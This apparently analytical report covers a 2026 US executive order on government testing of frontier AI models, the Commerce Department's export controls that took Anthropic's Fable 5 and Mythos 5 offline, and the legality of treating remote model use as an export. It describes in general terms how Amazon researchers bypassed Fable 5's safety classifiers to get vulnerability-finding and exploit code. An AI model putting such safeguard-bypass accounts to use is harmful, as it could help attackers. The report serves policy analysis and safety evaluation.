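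The order contains no procedure for what happens if government tests lead officials to conclude that a model is too dangerous to release. Before the signing, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that the draft would put off this question, and the signed version does too. Under the order, the lab may still release the model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The order sets no minimum interval between the two releases, and it does not explain how the 30 days would work for a lab that went straight to a public release.

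### Existing tests and Biden's reporting duty

The government was testing unreleased models before Trump signed the order. In August 2024, under Biden, CAISI's predecessor reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release (NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, and announced that it had renegotiated the earlier ones to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

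By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards. With full safeguards, a model might refuse a dangerous request, and testers would learn little about what it could do without them.

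The order therefore added less than many reports implied, but it did add an official category of covered models, a suggested period for access and a role for the government in choosing the first users. It also took the lead role away from the Commerce Department. Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing, and its agreements cover national security risks in general. Under the order, the Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security design the process, the NSA director decides which models are covered, and the Commerce Secretary is one of several officials they consult.

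This followed a dispute within the administration, in which the Commerce Department wanted to keep its lead and the intelligence agencies wanted to take over. Kahn notes that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to classified information or the NSA's knowledge of advanced hacking. Even so, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected CAISI to play a meaningful part in the reviews because it has so much of the government's technical expertise. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House's influence had grown at CAISI too. Officials at the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

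Under Biden's reporting requirement, developers had to hand over information, including the results of their own safety tests, but not the models themselves. Under Trump's order, the government asks for access to the models, which lets officials run tests that a company has not thought of or would rather not run. Participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers refuse.

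### Voluntary in form, mandatory in effect?

Several critics doubt that AI companies could realistically refuse. Cooksey wrote that people still feared after the signing that a voluntary system would later become compulsory. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's actions since April together amount to a licensing regime, although none of them creates one alone.

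Under the order, a lab that declines to take part pays no fine, loses no contract and can release its model on schedule. The voluntary scheme would still work much like a mandatory one if companies expected refusing to hurt them more than taking part, but that pressure would have to come from outside the order.

By June 2026, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after the company rejected its contract terms. Press reports said that the White House had blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos before any order existed. Kahn described this as "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for one model. Later in June, the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to take two models offline, and OpenAI let officials approve the first customers for GPT-5.6 more than a month before the new framework was due.

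These cases show that the administration could influence a release without a licensing law. They are weaker evidence that it would punish a company for refusing a review, because none began with a refusal. Supporting the order evidently gave a company little protection, since the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic shortly after Anthropic had publicly called the order "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI."

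A voluntary review also becomes harder to skip once companies plan for it. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. If a company has already scheduled that time, taking part delays its release little further, and a lab that refuses may look as though it has something to hide.

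The pressure is unlikely to be equal. A large American lab that sells to federal agencies and needs the Commerce Department's goodwill has much more to lose than a foreign developer with few American customers. The critics are probably right about the practical effect on the leading American companies, but most of the pressure on them comes from the government's other powers rather than from Executive Order 14409. Frazier and Rozenshtein had hoped that an order would replace improvised interventions with a settled process. The order did not do so in its first month, and the framework that might have done so was still unpublished in September, although the White House had completed it in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

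## The Commerce Department order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Executive Order 14409, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Lutnick's order relied on a different power from the executive order. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. Lutnick withdrew the order eighteen days later, after negotiations with the company. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, describes these negotiations as "outside of public view". Most accounts of them rely on anonymous officials and on people close to Anthropic or Amazon, and these sources often contradict each other.

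### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, the public version, a less capable model called Opus 4.8 answered questions on certain subjects, including cybersecurity and biology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of customers who already had Mythos Preview. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, began selling Fable 5 the same day and promised "Mythos-level capabilities" to all its customers.

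Smaller AI systems called classifiers did much of the screening for Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. This "safety margin" annoyed users, but someone who got slightly past the classifiers would usually reach only harmless material.

Anthropic ranks jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor one reaches only into the safety margin, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Before the release, the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and outside testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic did not promise that none would ever be found, and warned at launch that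 no known safeguard could stop every attempt.

The government knew the release was coming. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified officials several times and they had not objected. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story, cites another person close to Anthropic who claimed the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Officials had also told the company to expect the first test of the new executive order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. But the agencies had until August to design the order's review process, so the test had no agreed rules.

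### Amazon's warning

In the days after the release, Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 and got past its safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's.

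Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and also sold Fable 5, so it had much to lose from a shutdown. Trump nevertheless told Axios (2026) that "a competitor and a part owner" had "turned Anthropic in". Reports differ on how far Jassy acted on his own initiative. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Either way, it is unclear whether Jassy expected officials to act as they did.

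At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, which did not name them. Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* also describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns.

### The calls of 12 June

On Friday morning Bessent, Sean Cairncross, Susie Wiles and other senior officials met to discuss the model. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt it had "proof".

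Officials then tried to reach Dario Amodei. Two of them claimed that Anthropic had said he was at a wellness retreat, which a company spokesperson called "absolutely false". A person close to Anthropic said the first request came around noon, Amodei was on the phone within 75 minutes, and other executives were available in the meantime. At 1 p.m., according to Axios' source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models. Officials cited a national security threat but gave no details.

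Amodei took part in three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick. He assumed there had been a misunderstanding and argued that a bypass this specific did not carry the risks of a broad jailbreak. He asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to another version of the Politico report, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, published by the privacy association IAPP, quotes a senior White House official who called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

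The two sides still disagree about whether Anthropic refused to fix the fault. David Sacks wrote on Saturday that Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak and refused to fix it (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. Both sides may be describing the same conversation. Officials wanted the model offline while Anthropic investigated, and Amodei wanted to see the evidence first.

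### The first letter and the shutdown

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or giving any foreign person access, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. He relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, though export control experts doubted that the rules cover a model that customers use remotely.

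News organisations that saw the letter described its reasoning differently. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters reported that he cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Anthropic complained that the letter lacked specific details. These accounts are consistent if Lutnick named a general danger but gave no evidence that it applied to these two models. In its statement that evening, Anthropic could only say what it understood the government's concern to be.

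Lutnick's order allowed Americans to keep using the models but restricted access for foreigners, even those inside the United States. Export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The restriction covered foreign students, foreign engineers at American companies and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Because it took effect immediately and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", the company turned off both models for all users by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available.

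Officials had demanded that afternoon that Anthropic take down both models completely, and the export order had the same effect a few hours later. Although cutting off American customers was formally Anthropic's choice, the officials almost certainly expected it.

### A week of talks

Anthropic's technical staff met officials online every day that weekend, then in person at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. Sacks had written that the problem "should be easily resolved". It proved harder because officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite. Many AI security experts say no one knows how to build such safeguards. By Tuesday the talks had ended with the controls still in place.

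Relations improved at the G7 summit in France, where Trump and Amodei took part in the same discussion on Wednesday. Trump told reporters that the talks were "going fine", according to Semafor. On Thursday Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint method for judging which future jailbreaks posed a serious danger. Anthropic would be able to meet such a standard because it could rank and repair jailbreaks, though it could not promise to prevent them all.

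### The second letter, 26 June

Lutnick partly relaxed the controls in a letter of 26 June, two weeks after the first. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

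Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". He credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and wrote that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but he did not explain what this involved.

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards, because it went only to a limited number of known organisations and the government could control the risk by approving them. Anyone could open an account and use Fable 5, so controlling its risk depended on safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had got past.

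### The withdrawal, 30 June

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on Tuesday 30 June. He announced on X that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", citing a BIS evaluation of the risk that the models could fall into the wrong hands. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* printed the statement and said it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

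Anthropic confirmed the withdrawal the same day and restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Its own statement describes two sets of changes.

The first was technical. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The classifier also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that some users complained within days that the model had got worse. The stricter classifier may be part of the reason.

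Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, lend staff to help test them, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. It would set aside computing power for government testing and research, and join the clearinghouse for software flaws that Executive Order 14409 had created. Some of this continued nearly two years of work with federal testers. The new classifier addressed Amazon's complaint, but these promises went well beyond it, which suggests that officials also wanted more influence over the next release.

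Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although the executive order that Trump had signed four weeks earlier did not give officials any authority to approve models. The government also kept its influence over Mythos 5 after the controls ended. Anthropic no longer needed a licence for any customer, but it was still coordinating with the government before giving more American and foreign partners access.

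Anthropic had strong financial reasons to settle. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it had filed confidentially to go public. Bove points out that selling shares would be harder if buyers feared the government could switch off the company's products at will. Anthropic's cooperation therefore doesn't show that it had come to share the government's view of the danger.

### How serious the bypass was

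Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Fox Business reported that administration officials believed this gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the researchers had exposed no ability unique to Mythos and that the model had done only routine defensive work.

To support this, Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, an attacker who bypassed Fable 5 in this way gained nothing they could not already get from other available models.

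Outside experts largely agreed with Anthropic's defense of its own product. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. She thought the report showed a model helping with the kind of work defenders need to do every day.

Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions. More than 40 people had signed by Sunday evening, 14 June, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Reuters soon counted more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* counted more than a hundred. The signatories included people from Adobe, Zoom, Nvidia and Google. They argued that other models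 had the same ability and that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

Stamos also said the demonstration code might have alarmed officials because a "proof of concept", which helps a security team fix a flaw by showing that it is real, can also give an attacker a starting point. Stamos said only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn such code into a complete automated attack, and Amazon did not claim that its researchers had got Fable 5 to search a whole operating system for flaws.

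The experts' case has limits. Moussouris received the report from Anthropic, and the letter's signatories may not all have read it. The NSA may also have drawn conclusions from the report that officials did not disclose. More importantly, Anthropic's comparison covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, and a more determined attacker might have obtained more. The researchers had got past the safeguards within about two days of the release. Anthropic itself considered the model behind those safeguards too dangerous for the public, so officials had some reason to fear that someone would soon find a more serious way around them.

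But that risk had existed since Anthropic released Fable 5, and officials had reportedly not objected. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI later examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's testers did not think Fable 5 was poorly protected on 12 June.

Export controls were also an awkward remedy. The order required Anthropic to cut off only foreigners, but an American criminal could have used the bypass just as easily. In The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called the tool "very poorly suited to what they are trying to do" because it kept the model from allies who needed it for their defence.

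In its 30 June statement, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points:

- how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily someone can find or obtain the technique.

By Anthropic's own account, Amazon's bypass would score low on the proposal's first two criteria. The others are harder to judge from public evidence. Anthropic is developing the proposal with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It favours the argument Anthropic made on 12 June, because a bypass scores low on the first criterion whenever competitors' models can do the same thing. That is still a sensible way to measure added risk, and the public evidence indicates that this bypass added very little.

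### The report of Chinese access

Reports about who was using Mythos better explain why Lutnick's order covered Mythos 5 than the jailbreak does. Amazon's researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, but Mythos 5 came without the classifiers they had to get past.

Albergotti reported on 13 June that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti relied on one anonymous source and did not identify the group or explain how it had got in or how the White House had found out. An Anthropic spokesperson said that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

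The Washington Post then reported that some weeks earlier, Anthropic had shown the administration a list of 111 organisations it planned to add to Project Glasswing, and officials had approved it. Anthropic later told them about roughly 50 more, which, according to Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, already had access. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

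Other outlets identified the company as SK Telecom. *Anthropic*, from the German technology news site Heise, attributes the identification to Wired. SK Telecom denied having links to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that several weeks before the order, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company, and that Anthropic had quickly done so.

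The two stories may describe the same episode, and a suspicion about a partner's connections may have turned into a report that a Chinese group had used the model. Officials have good reason to care, because a hostile government with access to Mythos could look for flaws in American systems or use the model's answers to train a copy. There is little public evidence that anyone in China used Mythos, and better evidence that the partner list had damaged the NSA's trust in Anthropic, though that also comes from unnamed sources.

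### Security, retaliation or a badly handled relationship

Suspicions about the government's motives appeared within days. On 15 June, Combs (2026) asked in a headline, *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* Sacks had already written that people who tied the order to the Pentagon dispute were "wrong".

Retaliation would explain why Lutnick acted only against Anthropic, even though other companies' models could reportedly do what had alarmed officials. It would also fit the 90-minute deadline and the lack of written evidence. An administration official gave Axios another reason, saying that no other model had passed the bar that Mythos set and that anything at that level would have to go through the administration. The government asked OpenAI two weeks later to limit GPT-5.6, which is consistent with that claim, although OpenAI did not receive an export order.

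Several facts count against retaliation. A major investor in Anthropic raised the alarm. The White House had been working with the company on Mythos since April. It apparently let the release of Fable 5 go ahead, although objecting beforehand would have been an easier way to hurt the company. It also lifted every restriction within three weeks, while Anthropic was still suing the Pentagon.

Trump's explanation supports neither side very well. In an interview published on 19 June, Axios asked whether he thought the company or its chief executive endangered the country. Trump replied, "Not now, but a week ago, maybe." He may therefore have regarded the company as a threat when Lutnick issued the order. He then praised Amodei, whom he had found "nice" and "smart" at the summit, and said Amodei had "responded very responsibly". Trump evidently cared how the company treated his officials, but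 he did not mention the Pentagon dispute as a reason for the order. He also refused to rule out using the Defense Production Act if the company did not cooperate.

Others put much of the blame on Anthropic. A Semafor opinion column argued that the company had praised its testing so highly that officials expected Fable 5 to be secure and were surprised when someone got past its safeguards. One source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix or pause the model. This view explains why a bypass that experts considered minor led to such a severe order, and why relations recovered once Anthropic sent engineers and offered more cooperation. It is less fair about the launch, because Anthropic had said openly that people would find jailbreaks. Poor communication also does not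 justify a worldwide shutdown if the danger was small.

A concern for security explains why the NSA was involved and why the order came one day after Jassy's warning. It also explains why known American organisations got Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable 5. It does not explain why officials thought the bypass was so dangerous when other models could reportedly do the same work.

The case that the June order was deliberate retaliation is much weaker than in the Pentagon dispute, where Hegseth and Emil Michael had put their anger at Anthropic's public statements in writing. The reports on the June order cite no comparable document. It is more likely that officials who already distrusted Anthropic over its list of Mythos partners mistook a minor bypass for a major one, and that Amodei's refusal to take the model down that afternoon convinced them the company was not listening.

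## Whether using an AI model counts as an export

Lutnick's order of 12 June relied on export law, which deals mainly with things that leave the country, such as machines, chips, blueprints and copies of software. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stayed on their servers while customers sent questions and received answers. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export controls because it targeted "the mere usage" of a model. Lutnick could require a licence for ordinary users only if letting foreigners use a model amounts to exporting it. No court is known to have ruled on that question, and since 2009 the Commerce Department had taken nearly the opposite view of other online software.

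### What the export rules control

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules on which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the United States. *Part 734* applies them to every item in the United States and every item of American origin abroad, apart from exceptions such as published books. The rules define "technology" as the information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a product.

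An item that falls under the EAR needs a licence only if another rule requires one, because of what the item is, where it is going, who will use it or what for. BIS can create such a requirement for a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without public notice or comment. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that BIS had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and nobody doubted that shipping a chip there was an export.

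The EAR's definition of an export covers the actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. It also covers the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a deemed export. The deemed-export rule applies to source code, the version of a program that programmers write and read, but expressly excludes object code, the version that a computer runs.

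A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" technology or source code, or when someone passes these on in speech or writing. Broadly, a foreign person is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident (green card holder).

### The letter and its two legal grounds

Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or transfer of the two models. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the requirement covered sending a model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. These phrases all describe moving the model or handing it over, but Anthropic and most of the lawyers who commented took them to include letting a customer use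 it online.

Lutnick's first legal ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and two groups of countries that include Iran and North Korea. A "military-intelligence end user" is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. A "military-intelligence end use" is work on weapons and other military items, from development to repair, that supports such an organisation.

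This section clearly allows BIS to act by letter. The law firm Mayer Brown also accepts, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis. The difficulty is that the order requires a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, although Canada, France and Japan are not on the list. Mayer Brown calls this requirement "without precedent". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

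Commerce can reasonably answer that section 744.22(b) also covers the risk of "diversion". A Chinese officer could open an account through a company in Canada, and Anthropic admitted that it could not check nationality in real time, so a ban limited to the listed countries would have been easy to evade. But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on almost any sensitive product sold online. BIS also reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial, so, oddly, an application from Anthropic to serve a Canadian hospital would have faced the same presumption as one to serve the GRU.

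Lutnick also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A model that can find flaws in every major operating system fits that description well. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

The procedure is harder to reconcile with the statute. The text on FindLaw lets the secretary control technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection, also on GovInfo, requires an interagency process involving the secretaries of defense, energy and state. The process must take into account whether foreign countries are developing the same technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether they would stop it from spreading. The public must also have a chance to comment. Anthropic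 had released the two models only three days before the letter, and there is no public sign that the government had put them through this process.

Commerce could reply that interim controls would be of little use if they had to wait for public comment. That is a sensible reading of "interim", but the statute's wording seems to limit interim controls to technology the government has already identified.

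Even if Lutnick met every condition in both provisions, Commerce would still have to show that using a model over the internet is an export, a question neither provision resolves.

### Three users

If a Canadian programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check a program for errors, the question travels to a server in the United States, the model runs there, and an answer travels back. The model itself stays in the United States. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes this as access to a capability rather than possession of a technology. If the answer includes a corrected program, Anthropic has arguably exported software, but Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models, not for the programs they write.

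Suppose a French student in Boston, on a student visa, asks the same question. Nothing leaves the country, so Commerce must rely on the deemed-export rule and show that the student received technology or source code. The student sees only the answer and receives no more of the model than the programmer in Toronto did. The government's case is slightly weaker for the student, because the exclusion of object code applies to deemed exports but not to shipments abroad. Even giving the student a complete program in object code would not be a deemed export.

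The government has a much better case when a foreign engineer at Anthropic can open the files containing the weights. With enough computing power, anyone who has the weights can run their own copy of the model. Rozenshtein calls the weights "the actual technology item itself", and Harvard Law Review agrees that giving someone access to them is probably a release.

In 2011, BIS said that cloud companies do not need deemed-export licences for foreign staff who maintain their systems. That opinion would not help the engineer much. According to Learn Export Compliance's summary, it covered customers' own content on the servers, and staff might still need a licence to see other controlled technology.

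The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for foreign employees, but cutting them off could also do the most damage to the order's purpose. Rozenshtein warned that it might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the fault, and would eventually make it hard for American AI companies to recruit abroad. Lutnick's second letter exempted those employees for Mythos 5. The legal argument was much weaker for foreign users of Fable 5, but they had to wait for the order's withdrawal on 30 June.

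### The case that access is not release

A release has to reveal the technology itself. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that someone who sees an item briefly has not necessarily received its technology, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release. Someone who asks Fable a question is in much the same position as a factory visitor who watches a machine at work and learns what it makes, but not how to build one.

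The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) took a similar view of cloud computing, in which customers run programs on another company's computers. It determined in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity this way is not subject to the EAR. The 2011 opinion on foreign staff built on this. As Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) explains, BIS reasoned that a cloud company that sends out no controlled software or technology is not an exporter, so its foreign administrators do not receive a deemed export by maintaining its systems.

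A 2014 opinion comes closest to the facts of Fable. A company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2014) about an online store that lets customers use all of the software's features without downloading it. BIS confirmed that this does not count as exporting the software to the user, even when the software is controlled (DeButts, 2014).

Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026 and that companies had widely relied on them. The opinions do not have the force of regulations, and BIS can change its position. But a court would expect BIS to explain why Fable differs from the software in the 2014 opinion.

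A bill in Congress also suggests that the existing law does not go this far. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both infer that lawmakers thought BIS needed the extra power. Their inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the bill was still pending in June and Congress sometimes legislates just to remove doubt.

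The exception for published software helps Anthropic less. The EAR do not cover software that a company has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example through subscriptions that anyone can buy. Harvard Law Review calls this a "plausible out", and anyone could subscribe to Fable 5. But Anthropic gave subscribers answers and kept the model itself secret. The argument also conflicts with Anthropic's better one, that users never receive the model. If they don't, Anthropic has hardly published it. The exception does not apply to Mythos 5, which only selected customers could use.

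### How Commerce could defend the order

Commerce could argue that access allows "distillation", in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model on them. The rival never sees the original weights but gains some of the model's abilities. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as China's DeepSeek do this to its models, so the company could not easily dismiss the danger. If enough access lets a rival make a rough copy, Commerce could say that providing access is a slow way of handing over the model.

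Harvard Law Review answers that the EAR already deal with a similar problem. A skilled engineer can sometimes work out a program's source code from its object code, though slowly and with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. Since the chance of reverse engineering does not make handing over object code a release, the chance of distillation should not make access to a model one either. Distillation also takes far more questions than an ordinary customer asks, so the risk is a good reason to limit bulk use or close suspicious accounts, but not to treat one question from a student in Boston as an export.

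Rozenshtein suggests avoiding the problem of release by treating individual answers as the controlled technology. The EAR cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks, and count the information necessary to develop or use them as technology. If Fable told a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, Anthropic would arguably have exported that information, just as if an employee had emailed it. This would apply whether the user was in Toronto or Boston.

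This is a good argument for controlling some answers, but it does not match Lutnick's order, which required a licence for the models themselves. His letter did not mention individual answers or identify the controlled products they might help someone make. The Harvard Law Review adds that the order covered answers the models had not yet generated, which looks like the "potential access" that BIS has said is not a release.

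Most answers also have nothing to do with hacking. Rozenshtein writes that Commerce would have to defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards could. The theory is therefore stronger for Mythos 5, which lacked some of the safeguards, than for Fable 5.

Commerce might also use a December 2024 BIS rule on software keys, the codes that let a customer use a program. If exporting the program requires a licence, so does exporting the key. A customer's login for Fable looks a little like a key. However, the rule does not mention cloud services, and BIS kept its cloud opinions on its website after adopting the rule. The argument would also be weak for the student in Boston, because a login is neither technology nor source code.

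Rozenshtein called the legal authority for the order "plausible", while Harvard Law Review called it "novel and uncertain". They differ partly because Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and could not yet tell whether it covered the weights, certain answers or all use of the models. The authority is plausible for the weights and perhaps for some answers, but the published text offers much weaker support for a ban on all foreign use.

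### Other legal routes

In January 2025, in the last days of Biden's presidency, BIS added an entry for model weights to the Commerce Control List, its list of controlled products. The entry, 4E091, was part of the AI Diffusion Rule and applied to the most powerful models whose developers keep the weights private. An exception would have let companies based in the United States export such weights to any country not under an arms embargo, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In May 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

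The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, although nobody enforced it, because Commerce had announced a rescission without completing the procedure. Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein are therefore not quite right to describe the rule as rescinded.

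Lutnick could hardly have revived it for Anthropic alone after his department had called it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Reviving it would not have affected ordinary users anyway, because they never receive the model's weights.

Mayer Brown suggests using category 0Y521, where BIS can place a new technology while it decides on a permanent classification. BIS would publish the technical threshold, so every developer would know which models it covered. This would be fairer than a letter to one company, but it would not settle whether remote use is an export.

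Sanctions law covers services more directly than export controls do. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control can prohibit transactions with foreigners, and its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. BIS warned years ago, as Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out, that the Treasury might restrict cloud computing for sanctioned people and countries even where BIS did not.

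But IEEPA does not allow restrictions on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review also considers Executive Order 13873, which concerns foreign threats to American information technology, but finds it a poor fit because the order targets imports and requires officials to decide which countries or people are foreign adversaries.

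### The Legion lawsuit

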